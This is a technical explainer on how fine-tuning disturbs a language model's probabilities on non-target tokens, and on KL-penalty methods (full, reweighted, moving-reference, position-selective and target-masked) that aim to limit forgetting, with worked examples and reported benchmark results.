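# Constraining the non-target output distribution during fine-tuning: effects on forgetting, specialisation and overfitting

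## What fine-tuning does to the tokens it is not trained on

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a fairly small set of examples, after much longer training on general text (pretraining). Developers use it to make a general model write legal prose, answer medical questions or follow instructions. At each position in the example text, the usual training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The remaining probability can be spread over the other words in any way without changing the loss. But that spread carries information from pretraining about which continuations are reasonable, and fine-tuning disturbs it. Several recent methods penalise changes to the output distribution, in the hope of keeping abilities the model already had.

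### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. For any stretch of preceding text, the context, it gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network first produces a score for each token, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

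pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Raising one token's logit increases this sum, which lowers the probability of every other token even if the other logits don't change.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary in which every word can reasonably follow "So long and thanks for". Their model has logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

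Training compares these probabilities with a real text, in which the token that comes next is called the target token. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is a weighted sum of minus the log probability of each token in the vocabulary, where the target has a weight of 1 and every other token has a weight of 0. The loss therefore equals minus the log of the target's probability. Pretraining minimises the average of this loss over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss over the new examples, starting from the pretrained model. A frozen copy of the pretrained model, kept for comparison, is called the base model.

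### The gradient on every other token

To reduce the loss, training needs its gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each logit rose a little. Substituting the softmax into cross-entropy gives a loss of −z_target + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The first part contributes −1 to the gradient on the target's logit and nothing elsewhere. The second part contributes pₖ to the gradient on every logit, so the full result is:

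- for the target token, its predicted probability minus 1;
- for every other token, its predicted probability.

Each gradient descent step raises the target's logit and lowers all the others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, distinguishes the intended upward pressure on the target from the downward pressure on the other tokens, which exists only because probabilities must sum to 1. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) likewise describes this suppression as an implicit by-product of softmax normalisation.

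Suppose the new examples are customer-service letters, and one reads "So long and thanks for your patience". The target is "your". The table shows one step of gradient descent on Jurafsky and Martin's four logits, with a deliberately large step size of 1. The last two columns give the non-target distribution, which leaves out the target and rescales the other three probabilities to sum to 1.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after | Non-target share before | Non-target share after |
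|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | +0.44 | 0.30 | 0.520 | 0.478 |
| the | 0.33 | +0.33 | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.397 |
| your (target) | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0.37 | – | – |
| that | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.095 | 0.125 |

*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) points out that the downward push on a token equals the probability the model currently gives it. The strongest push is therefore on "all", the continuation to which the base model gave the highest probability. A misspelling with the same probability, 0.44, would be pushed down just as hard, because the push doesn't depend on whether the token is good English. Training also changes the relative probabilities of the alternatives. "All" goes from 5.5 times as likely as "that" to 3.8 times as likely, although the letter contained no evidence about either word.

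The loss has no term that restores that ratio. Once "your" has a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy is the same whether the remaining 0.01 goes to "all" or to a nonsensical token.

The gradient lowers every non-target token's logit and the combined probability of those tokens, but an individual token's probability can still rise. *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, gives the common but slightly inaccurate description that the gradient lowers the probability of every non-target token. If the letter had read "thanks for that", the same step would cut "all" and "the" so sharply that "your" would rise slightly, from 0.148 to 0.150. The effect is messier still in a real network, because training changes the logits indirectly, by adjusting the network's internal weights. The same weights produce the logits in every other context, so training on a letter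 about patience can alter the model's answers on history or arithmetic.

Pretraining uses the same loss but leaves sensible alternatives in place because similar contexts recur with different continuations. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the gradient for any desired distribution Q as pₖ − Qₖ. With a single observed token, Q is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. But if the same context, or many like it, appears thousands of times with different continuations, the gradients average out and Q becomes the frequency of each continuation. If "all" follows 44% of the time, the average gradient is zero for a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44. A small fine-tuning set may contain a given context only once, in which case several passes over the data repeat the same target and the model never sees the other continuations there.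 *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the damage done by fine-tuning to the mismatch between this single target and the base model's predictions, which often rate several continuations as about equally plausible.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. It replaces a d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r caps the number of independent directions in the change BA and sets the number of trainable values at r(d + k) instead of dk. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 3% as many values as full fine-tuning.

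LoRA freezes the base weights W₀ and trains a low-rank update BA that is added to them. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. If LoRA is applied to all the weight matrices, raising the rank brings its expressiveness close to that of full fine-tuning. Removing BA restores the original weights, which makes it easy to run the base model during training. Freezing W₀ does not freeze the outputs, because they depend on both W₀ and BA. Cross-entropy also produces the same gradient on the logits whichever weights are trained.

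### Measuring the distance from the base model

A penalty on changed outputs needs a measure of change. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. In the forward direction, P is the base model and Q is the fine-tuned model, so the divergence is weighted by the base model's probabilities. The reverse direction swaps the models, so the fine-tuned model's probabilities become the weights.

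In the four-word example, suppose fine-tuning cuts "all" from 0.44 to 0.01 and adds the difference to "your". The forward divergence is about 1.5 and the reverse about 0.75 (with natural logarithms). If "all" then shrinks towards zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse levels off near 0.8. Suppose instead that the new data raise a technical term from 0.001 in the base model to 0.5 and roughly halve the probability of every other token. The forward divergence is then only about 0.7 and the reverse about 2.8. A forward penalty therefore penalises the loss of tokens that were likely under the base model heavily, and new vocabulary comparatively lightly. Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mask the Target*, call the forward direction "mode-covering" and prefer it for retaining old behaviour for that reason.

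Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, and lower is better. At a single position it is 1 divided by the target's probability, so the step in the table lowers perplexity from about 7 to 2.7 where the next word is "your" and raises it from 2.3 to 3.3 where the next word is "all". If fine-tuning makes an alternative less likely, perplexity therefore rises at positions where that alternative is the correct token. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model avoids this problem if both use the same tokeniser.

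### Forgetting and overfitting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities the base model had, measured on data unrelated to the fine-tuning task. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the rise in cross-entropy on pretraining text. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses the average drop in accuracy over tasks other than the one in training. However, a model that loses ten answers it used to get right and gains ten others shows no drop in average accuracy. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) avoids this problem by counting individual questions that the model answered correctly before and wrongly after, with a correction for lucky guesses. The broadest definition is in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which counts any change in the model's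 outputs on earlier data as forgetting, even if the change is harmless.

Overfitting occurs when a model gets worse on unseen data from the fine-tuning task while its fit to the training examples keeps improving. It usually shows up as a U-shaped curve in cross-entropy on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but are kept out of training. This cross-entropy falls to a minimum and then climbs, even as cross-entropy on the training examples keeps falling. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also limits the term to data of the same kind as the training set, so a worse score in another subject is not evidence of overfitting.

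Forgetting and overfitting can each occur without the other. A model that makes a single pass over a very large collection of biomedical articles might forget without overfitting. Its predictions on unseen biomedical articles would improve until the end of training, but it would become worse at answering history questions. A model trained for fifty passes over two hundred customer-service letters, with plenty of its old training text mixed in, might overfit without forgetting. It would memorise the names and order numbers in the letters and predict new letters worse than it did after the third pass, but the old text would preserve its knowledge of history and its arithmetic.

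Forgetting and overfitting also need different checks. Developers commonly guard against overfitting by stopping training at the bottom of the U-curve, but that curve doesn't measure performance on history questions. A method that reduces forgetting needs separate evidence that it reduces overfitting.

### Training without the old data

As the second of those imaginary models suggests, the most direct protection against forgetting is to keep training on some of the old data, which is called replay. Bethune and colleagues note that if a fraction p of the examples comes from the pretraining text, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss on the new data plus p times the loss on the old. The loss on the old text then acts as a penalty on forgetting. Replay also brings back the missing targets, since "thanks for" is followed by "all" somewhere in the old text.

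Often only the original developer can do this. Marek and colleagues describe pretraining data as frequently "massive, proprietary, or unavailable", and say that most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are released without it. Xu and colleagues say that the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests are typically unavailable too. Public data can be used instead, but it may differ from the model's actual training data.

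The model can also write its own replay data, because a language model can generate text resembling what it trained on. This only partly makes up for not having the original training data, since someone still has to generate the text and train on it, and the text has to cover the abilities worth keeping. Chat models may also be poor at writing users' questions, because their later training often scores only the assistant's replies, and there is no obvious way to collect a set of questions that represents everything the model knows. Marek and colleagues work around this by giving the model only a start-of-document marker and letting it continue.

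Xu and colleagues work in the stricter, replay-free setting, which uses no old text, real or generated. They have only the new examples and the base model, but they can run the base model on those examples to get a full set of next-token probabilities at every position. At one position, for example, the base model assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", where the training text has only "your".

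## Penalising change in the whole output distribution

The simplest way to use the base model's probabilities is to penalise the fine-tuned model for moving away from them. At every position in the new text, the full KL penalty takes the forward KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned model over the whole vocabulary, target token included. Training then minimises

loss = −log p(target) + λ × KL(base‖fine-tuned)

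where λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, the base model's predictions count for more and the training text for less.

### From distillation to fine-tuning

The penalty comes from knowledge distillation, a technique for transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the small model to match the large model's full set of output probabilities, known as soft targets. They first divided the logits by a temperature above 1, which flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities matter more. They also found that training worked better with a weighted average of two losses, one against the soft targets and one against the correct labels. A small model usually can't match the soft targets exactly, so it helps if its errors lean towards the correct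 answer.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) used distillation for a different purpose, which was to preserve an image classifier's performance on an old task while it learned a new one. The teacher was the network itself before it learned the new task, and the old training images were assumed to be unavailable. Suppose a network that recognises animals has to learn types of room. The method first runs every room photograph through the original network and records the animal probabilities, however meaningless they are for a picture of a kitchen. Training then fits the new room labels while keeping the animal outputs close to the recorded ones. A larger weight on the recorded outputs favours the old task over the new one. A later study, *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021), used the settings Li and Hoiem had suggested, a temperature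 of 2 and equal weights for the two losses. Speech recognition researchers had used a similar KL penalty as early as 2013 to adapt models with little data.

Li and Hoiem's image classifier had separate outputs for the old and new tasks, so it could in principle label the kitchen correctly and still reproduce the old animal probabilities. A language model has a single distribution over the next token, and fitting it to the training text usually conflicts with matching the base model's distribution.

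### The mixed target

The result of this conflict has a simple form. Let qᵥ be the base model's probability for token v and pᵥ the fine-tuned model's. Writing out the KL divergence turns the loss into

−log p_target − λ Σᵥ qᵥ log pᵥ + λ Σᵥ qᵥ log qᵥ

The last sum involves only the frozen base model, so training can't change it. What remains is a weighted sum of −log pᵥ, in which the target token has a weight of 1 + λq_target and every other token has a weight of λqᵥ. The weights add up to 1 + λ. Dividing by this total gives a probability distribution r:

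- for the target token, r = (1 + λq_target) / (1 + λ);
- for every other token, r = λqᵥ / (1 + λ).

Adding the penalty is therefore the same as training with cross-entropy towards r, apart from a constant factor in the loss. The distribution r puts a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the observed token and λ/(1 + λ) on the base model's distribution. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) state this identity in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*. It holds only for the forward direction and a temperature of 1.

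In the customer-service letter example, the base model gave "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, and the target was "your". With λ = 1, the mixed target gives them 0.22, 0.16, 0.57 and 0.04. "All" is still 5.5 times as likely as "that", as it was in the base model. This holds for any positive λ, because the formula multiplies every non-target probability by the same number. A model that reached the mixed target would keep the base model's non-target distribution exactly, and λ would affect only how probability is split between the target and the other tokens. This is why some methods leave the target token out of the penalty.

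The penalty adds λ(pₖ − qₖ) to the cross-entropy gradient on each logit. At the start the two models are identical, so this term is zero and the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. After the large step shown earlier, the probability of "all" has fallen to 0.30. Cross-entropy still pushes its logit down with a gradient of magnitude 0.30, but the penalty now pushes it up with a gradient of magnitude 0.14. The two cancel when the probability reaches 0.22.

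### A ceiling on the target token

The same formula limits how much of the new text the model can learn. Under cross-entropy alone, the best probability for a target that always follows its context is 1. With the penalty, it is (1 + λq)/(1 + λ), where q is the base model's probability for that token. If q is 0.1 and λ is 1, the best probability is 0.55.

| Base model's probability for the target | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
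|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The ceiling is lowest for tokens to which the base model gave low probability, and these are often the ones that fine-tuning is meant to teach. Further passes over the same examples don't raise it, because the mixed target stays the same. The ceiling is the probability that minimises the loss at one position taken alone, so training on other positions can still push the probability above or below it through the shared weights.

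With a ceiling of 0.55, the training token is still the most likely token. In general, it is the most likely if the base model's probability for its top token exceeds its probability for the training token by less than 1/λ, which is always true when λ is 1 or below. At higher λ, another token can become the most likely if the base model is confident in it. For example, if λ = 2 and the base model gives the training token 0.05 and another token 0.9, the mixed target gives them 0.37 and 0.60.

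Reversing the KL divergence also puts a ceiling on the target's probability, but at a different value. Setting the gradient to zero gives log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))] = 1/(λp), where p is the target's optimal probability. With λ = 1 and q = 0.001, p is about 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the forward penalty. At λ = 0.1, the reverse penalty has the higher ceiling, about 0.97 compared with 0.91. Results for one direction are therefore a poor guide to results for the other at the same λ.

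The ceiling's practical effect depends on the weight. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 transcripts of software agents at work, with and without a forward penalty of λ = 0.1. The ceiling had little effect on learning, since average cross-entropy on unseen transcripts was 0.377 with the penalty and 0.376 without. KL divergence from the base model was 0.043 with the penalty and 0.073 without. But the penalty didn't prevent a loss of accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The base model answered 151 of 198 correctly, the ordinarily fine-tuned model 133 and the penalised model 130.

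Three other papers report similarly weak results from adding a KL penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. Each uses this combination as a baseline for its own method, so it may have been tuned less carefully. Their own methods change the loss on the target, the reference model or the positions where the penalty applies.

### Changing the weight on the target

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT; Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the forward KL penalty and changes the cross-entropy term. It builds on Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The multiplier greatly weakens the push towards surprising tokens, which have the largest gradients in ordinary fine-tuning. But Dynamic Fine-Tuning has no term that keeps the model close to the base model, and Zhu and colleagues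 found that the model drifted far from the base on medical questions. ASFT adds the KL penalty to stop this drift, with λ = 0.05 in the main experiments.

The mixed-target identity needs adjusting for ASFT because the ratio between the two terms is no longer fixed. At any point in training, ASFT behaves like the ordinary penalised loss with an effective weight of λ divided by the target token's current probability. This weight is about 0.06 for a token at 0.9, where the base model contributes little to the mixed target, and 50 for a token at 0.001, where the base model supplies 98% of it. Because the weight falls as the token becomes more likely, ASFT is most conservative on the tokens to which the model currently gives the lowest probability.

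When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, ASFT raised its average accuracy on three medical tests from 31.4% to 42.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 33.4%, Dynamic Fine-Tuning 29.2%, and ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty 31.0%, slightly below the base model. The penalty therefore helped only when combined with the reweighted loss. On code, ASFT scored only slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning (27.0% against 26.4%). All these tests measure skill in the subject of the training data, so they are evidence of better learning. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically study which abilities the method might lose.

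They also compared the two directions of KL on the medical tests. The forward penalty consistently improved results, and the best weight was around 0.1.

Running the base model during training takes extra memory and time. Li and Hoiem could record their old network's outputs once, but doing the same for a language model would mean storing tens of thousands of probabilities for every token of training text. ASFT instead keeps a frozen copy of the base model in memory. For full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B, this raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%. With LoRA, a single copy can serve as both the frozen base model and the model being trained. Memory use then fell to 41 gigabytes, but accuracy on the medical tests also fell, to 39.5%.

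The largest model in a published use of ASFT has 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any one token. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer fine-tuned this open model, GLM-5.2, to carry out long tasks with software tools. Writer made one pass over a small set of machine-written examples, with a very low learning rate and λ = 0.1. The resulting model beat Writer's previous default model on all six reported benchmarks, but this is weak evidence about the penalty because the two models are different products. Writer also compared ASFT with ordinary fine-tuning in its development runs, but the report gives no scores for them.

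Writer also trained Palmyra x6 with a substitute for the full KL divergence that takes less computation. At each position, the penalty is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the base model's probability for the target token divided by the fine-tuned model's. It is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. Its average would estimate a KL divergence if the tokens were sampled from the fine-tuned model, but Writer computed it on the training text. The penalty therefore depends only on the target's probability, as cross-entropy does, so neither term directly limits change in the non-target distribution.

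Without its usual system message, Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 for safety on adversarial prompts, compared with 58.4 for its base model. The two scored nearly the same for answering harmless prompts. Du and colleagues had expected the penalty to limit drift in refusals, but the single pass and low learning rate could explain the small change just as well.

### Moving the reference

A fixed base model pulls in the same direction throughout training, even once the model has learned something useful that the base model lacked. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, argue that this makes the gradients of the two terms conflict and holds back learning. Their alternative, Anchored Learning, replaces the fixed reference with one that moves:

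1. Fine-tune the base model in the ordinary way and freeze the result.
2. Start again from the base model.
3. At each position, build a target distribution partway between the current model and the frozen fine-tuned one.
4. Train the current model towards that target for a few passes over the data, then build a new target and repeat.

Each target is close to the current model. If the target mixes the two models' probabilities with weight α on the fine-tuned model, its KL divergence from the current model is at most α times the fine-tuned model's. By default, Wang and colleagues average the two models' logits equally and run five rounds.

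If every round reached its target exactly, the base model's weight would halve each time and end at 1/32, or about 3%. On the training text, the final model would then behave almost the same as the ordinary fine-tuned model, which forgot. Any protection against forgetting must therefore come from training in small steps, or from rounds that stop short of their targets.

Anchored Learning preserved most of the general performance of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when the model was fine-tuned on iGSM, a set of synthetic school maths problems. Accuracy on iGSM rose from 18% to 94%, while the average over six general benchmarks fell from 57% to 53%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100% on iGSM but scored below 4% on every general benchmark. Cutting its learning rate to a tenth gave 93% on iGSM and a general average of 50%, so most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was possible without a moving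 reference. The fixed KL baseline reached only 61% on iGSM and a general average of 12%, but it used the reverse direction with λ = 0.2, so it doesn't test the forward penalty. Anchored Learning typically takes 1.5 to 2 times as much training time and memory as ordinary fine-tuning.

Proximal SFT limits the size of each update and has no fixed goal other than fitting the training text. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapted it from proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that prevents large changes between successive versions of a model. They keep a recent copy of the model and compare the target token's current probability with its probability in the copy. Once the ratio passes 1 + ε, usually 1.28, that token contributes no further gradient until the copy is refreshed a few steps later.

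This limits how fast a target token's probability can rise but, unlike the full KL penalty, doesn't limit the total rise. A token that starts at a probability of 0.1 can reach 0.128 before the first refresh and 0.164 before the second, and ten refreshes are enough to take it close to 1. The ratio involves only the target token, so the method doesn't directly constrain how the other tokens share the remaining probability.

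Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long worked solutions to maths problems. Proximal SFT averaged 47.0% on maths tests and 61.3% on tests in other areas, compared with 48.0% and 57.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gap outside maths came from one instruction-following benchmark, where ordinary fine-tuning cut the score from 74% to 54% and Proximal SFT left it at 73%. A KL penalty with λ = 0.5 averaged 47.1% on maths and 57.4% elsewhere, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

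They also tried never refreshing the copy, which limits the total change from the original model instead of the change since the last refresh. A target token that starts at a probability of 0.1 then stops receiving gradient once it reaches 0.128. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose only from 11% to 13%, while versions with refreshes reached 19% to 23%. Even with refreshes, a model trained this way can learn too little. In Li and colleagues' experiment with software agents, the model trained with this method stayed closest to the base model but solved 53 of 89 programming tasks, one fewer than the base model. Its learning rate was a fiftieth of that used for the other methods, which may account for part of the shortfall.

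### Varying the penalty by position

All the methods so far apply the same rule at every position. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Entropy-KL Selective Fine-Tuning (EKSFT), which separates the positions where the model imitates the text from those where it stays near the base model. EKSFT ranks the positions in each batch by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and separately by KL divergence from the base model. It selects every position in the top 20% of either ranking. About half of the selected positions are in the top 20% of both, so the method selects roughly 27% of all positions.

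At the selected positions, EKSFT replaces cross-entropy with a reverse KL penalty and a term that rewards high entropy. At all other positions, it uses cross-entropy with no penalty. Liu and colleagues call this masking, but they mask whole positions in the text, whereas the masked KL penalty removes only the target token from the distribution at each position.

The argument for this choice of positions is that where the model is unsure, the target has a low probability and cross-entropy produces a large gradient, so a few uncertain positions can dominate an update. Liu and colleagues trained on 3,000 worked maths solutions and measured accuracy on four competition-level tests. With Qwen3-8B, EKSFT averaged 43.1% and ordinary fine-tuning 39.1%, but with the smaller Qwen3-4B the difference was under one point. Adding the same two extra terms to cross-entropy at every position gave about 40.5%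 with Qwen3-8B. Selecting positions at random did much worse than EKSFT on Qwen3-4B, although that control covered only 10% of positions. These tests again measure the skill being trained, so they don't show whether EKSFT preserves unrelated abilities.

Li and colleagues' method, Privilege-Guided SFT, varies the strength of the penalty more gradually. It uses the mixed target directly but chooses a new weight for each turn in an agent's transcript. To set the weight, it gives the frozen base model a hint about the agent's next action and measures how much this raises the probabilities of the turn's tokens. The observed tokens get a high weight in the mixed target if the hint makes the turn much more predictable, but the base model's distribution gets most of the weight if the wording stays hard to predict even with the hint.

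On Qwen3.5-4B, this method solved 59 of the 89 programming tasks, as many as ordinary fine-tuning, and answered 150 of the 198 science questions, one fewer than the base model. Li and colleagues then trained a model with the same weight of 0.35 on the observed token in every turn, which is close to the method's average and equivalent to a full KL penalty with λ of about 1.9. This model stayed slightly nearer to the base model on unseen transcripts, but solved only 50 programming tasks and answered 140 science questions. It did better on a separate coding benchmark, where it solved 72 of 120 problems and the original method solved 61. Some of these differences may be due to chance because there were so few training runs, but two models at a similar average distance from the base model can retain different abilities.

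## Leaving the target token out of the penalty

The full KL penalty limits how far the target token's probability can rise because it penalises any increase over the base model's value. Masked KL penalties avoid this by removing the target from both models' distributions before comparing them. Only cross-entropy then acts on the target, while the penalty acts on how each model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Target-Masked KL (TMKL; Xu et al., 2026) and Local-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning (LP-SFT; Wang et al., 2026) both work this way.

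### Splitting the KL divergence

The case for removing the target rests on an identity that splits the full KL divergence into three parts. Let q be the base model's probability for the target and p the fine-tuned model's. For any other token v, let q̂ᵥ and p̂ᵥ be its shares of the two non-target distributions, so that qᵥ = (1 − q)q̂ᵥ and pᵥ = (1 − p)p̂ᵥ. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities for v then has two terms:

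log(qᵥ/pᵥ) = log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + log(q̂ᵥ/p̂ᵥ)

KL divergence weights each log ratio by qᵥ and adds them up. Including the target's own log ratio, the total is

KL(base‖fine-tuned) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + (1 − q) KL(q̂‖p̂)

- Part (i), q log(q/p), depends on the target's probability.
- Part (ii), (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), depends on the combined probability of all the other tokens.
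- Part (iii), (1 − q) KL(q̂‖p̂), depends on the shape of the non-target distribution, meaning how the other tokens share their combined probability.

The identity is exact. Parts (i) and (ii) add up to the KL divergence over two outcomes, that the next token is the target or that it isn't. Their sum is therefore zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, although either part alone can be negative.

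Suppose the base model gives the target token a probability of 0.1, token A 0.6 and token B 0.3. The table shows two possible results of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned probabilities (target, A, B) | Part (i) | Part (ii) | Part (iii) | Full KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.195 | 0.989 | 0.208 | 1.002 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.195 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.794 |

Both models have learned the target equally well. In the top row, B has become more likely than A, reversing the base model's order, while in the bottom row A is still twice as likely as B. Yet the full divergence is only about a fifth lower in the bottom row, because most of it comes from the rise in the target's probability. The target's share is even larger in the customer-service letter, where one step of ordinary fine-tuning produces a full KL divergence of about 0.125, and 0.120 of that comes from the rise in the probability of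 "your".

### Which parts oppose cross-entropy

The gradient of parts (i) and (ii) together on the target's logit is p − q, while that of cross-entropy is p − 1. When p is below q, both gradients are negative and the penalty helps the model learn the target. Once p exceeds q, the penalty pushes the target's logit down, against cross-entropy. This is the case for most of fine-tuning on unfamiliar text, because the base model gives many of the new tokens a low probability q.

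Part (iii) has no gradient on the target's logit, because the non-target distribution is a softmax over the other logits. Adding the same amount to all of those logits also leaves the distribution unchanged. The gradient of KL(q̂‖p̂) on the logit of a non-target token v is p̂ᵥ − q̂ᵥ, the difference between the token's shares of the non-target probability in the two models.

For the model at (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the gradients are as follows. A negative gradient means that training raises the logit.

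| Token | Cross-entropy | Full KL penalty (λ = 1) | Masked KL penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −0.30 | +0.60 | 0 |
| A | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| B | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.33 |

With the full penalty, the net gradient on the target is +0.30, so training lowers the probability of the token in the training text. This is consistent with the ceiling of 0.55 for a target that starts at 0.1. The full penalty also raises B's logit, because B's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. The masked penalty lowers B's logit, because B's share of the non-target probability has risen from one-third in the base model to two-thirds.

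At (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), A and B have kept their relative proportions, so the masked penalty has no gradient. The full penalty still has a gradient of +0.60 on the target, −0.40 on A and −0.20 on B, all of which works to undo what the model has learned about the target.

This separation applies only to the logits at one position. Wang and colleagues point out that the penalty can still affect the target indirectly through the shared weights.

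### Target-Masked KL

TMKL keeps part (iii) and drops the rest. At each position where the model is learning to produce the text, it works as follows:

1. Run the frozen base model and the fine-tuned model on the same preceding text.
2. Remove the target token from both distributions.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, which is 1 − q for the base model and 1 − p for the fine-tuned model.
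4. Compute the forward KL divergence between the two results, over the whole remaining vocabulary.

The average over positions, multiplied by λ, is then added to ordinary cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues use λ = 1.

TMKL also drops the factor 1 − q in front of part (iii). In the example above, this raises the penalty only from 0.208 to 0.231, but the change is much larger where the base model already gave the target a high probability. At q = 0.9, the factor is 0.1, so dropping it makes the penalty ten times as large. TMKL therefore gives the alternatives the same weight whether they share 10% of the probability or 99%.

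Xu and colleagues argue that dropping the factor does little harm, because the base model gives most targets in unfamiliar text a low probability, which makes the factor close to 1. Their measurements suggest that it is often well below 1. The smaller of their two main base models had a perplexity of 3.21 on the maths text used for fine-tuning, so the geometric mean of its target probabilities was 0.31. The arithmetic mean must be at least as high, so the factor averages at most 0.69. For the larger model on biomedical articles, the perplexity of 7.18 gives an upper limit of 0.86.

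Dropping the factor therefore strengthens the whole penalty, much as a higher λ would. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the version without the factor prevented forgetting better, but they acknowledge that they did not adjust λ to make the comparison fair. The improvement could come from the stronger penalty rather than from treating positions equally.

Dividing by 1 − q or 1 − p causes numerical trouble when the target's probability is close to 1. TMKL skips positions where the base model gives the target more than 0.9999, which excluded 0.10% to 0.21% of positions in the three settings Xu and colleagues measured. It also keeps the fine-tuned model's denominator from falling below one in a million, a limit that fewer than 0.01% of positions reached. The KL calculation uses 32-bit numbers, while the rest of training uses 16-bit ones. Taking a softmax directly over the non-target logits would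 give the same distributions without dividing by a tiny number, so these precautions are implementation details.

### Positions with several plausible continuations

LP-SFT applies the masked penalty to a short list of likely alternatives instead of the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues based this choice on a study of how language models distribute probability when more than one continuation is reasonable.

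Wang and colleagues used two measures of the effective number of candidate tokens at a position. N₁ is the exponential of the entropy, and N₂ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Both equal k if k tokens are equally likely and all others have zero probability. Otherwise, N₂ is smaller than N₁. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an N₁ of 2.83 and an N₂ of 2.67. Wang and colleagues call a position a plateau of order k if N₁ is within 0.3 of k and N₂ is more than 95% of N₁. The example meets the first condition for k = 3 but not the second, because N₂ is only 94% of N₁.

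They computed both measures over the 30 likeliest tokens, for three models of different sizes and designs, on general instructions, code and maths. Positions where several tokens were almost equally likely clustered around whole-number values of N₁, particularly 1 to 5 and 10. Small plateaus often occur where a sentence could continue in a few ways:

- After "we multiply both sides", a model gave "of" and "by" a probability of 0.5 each.
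- After "Now," in a worked calculation, it gave "divide", "let" and "we" a third each.
- In the middle of an algebraic expression, it gave a quarter each to a plus sign and a minus sign, with and without a space in front.

The algebra example shows that the number of tokens can overstate the number of real choices, because a plus sign means the same with or without a space. Large plateaus mostly reflect missing information, as in dates, web addresses and random identifiers. The cluster at 10 comes largely from positions where any digit could follow.

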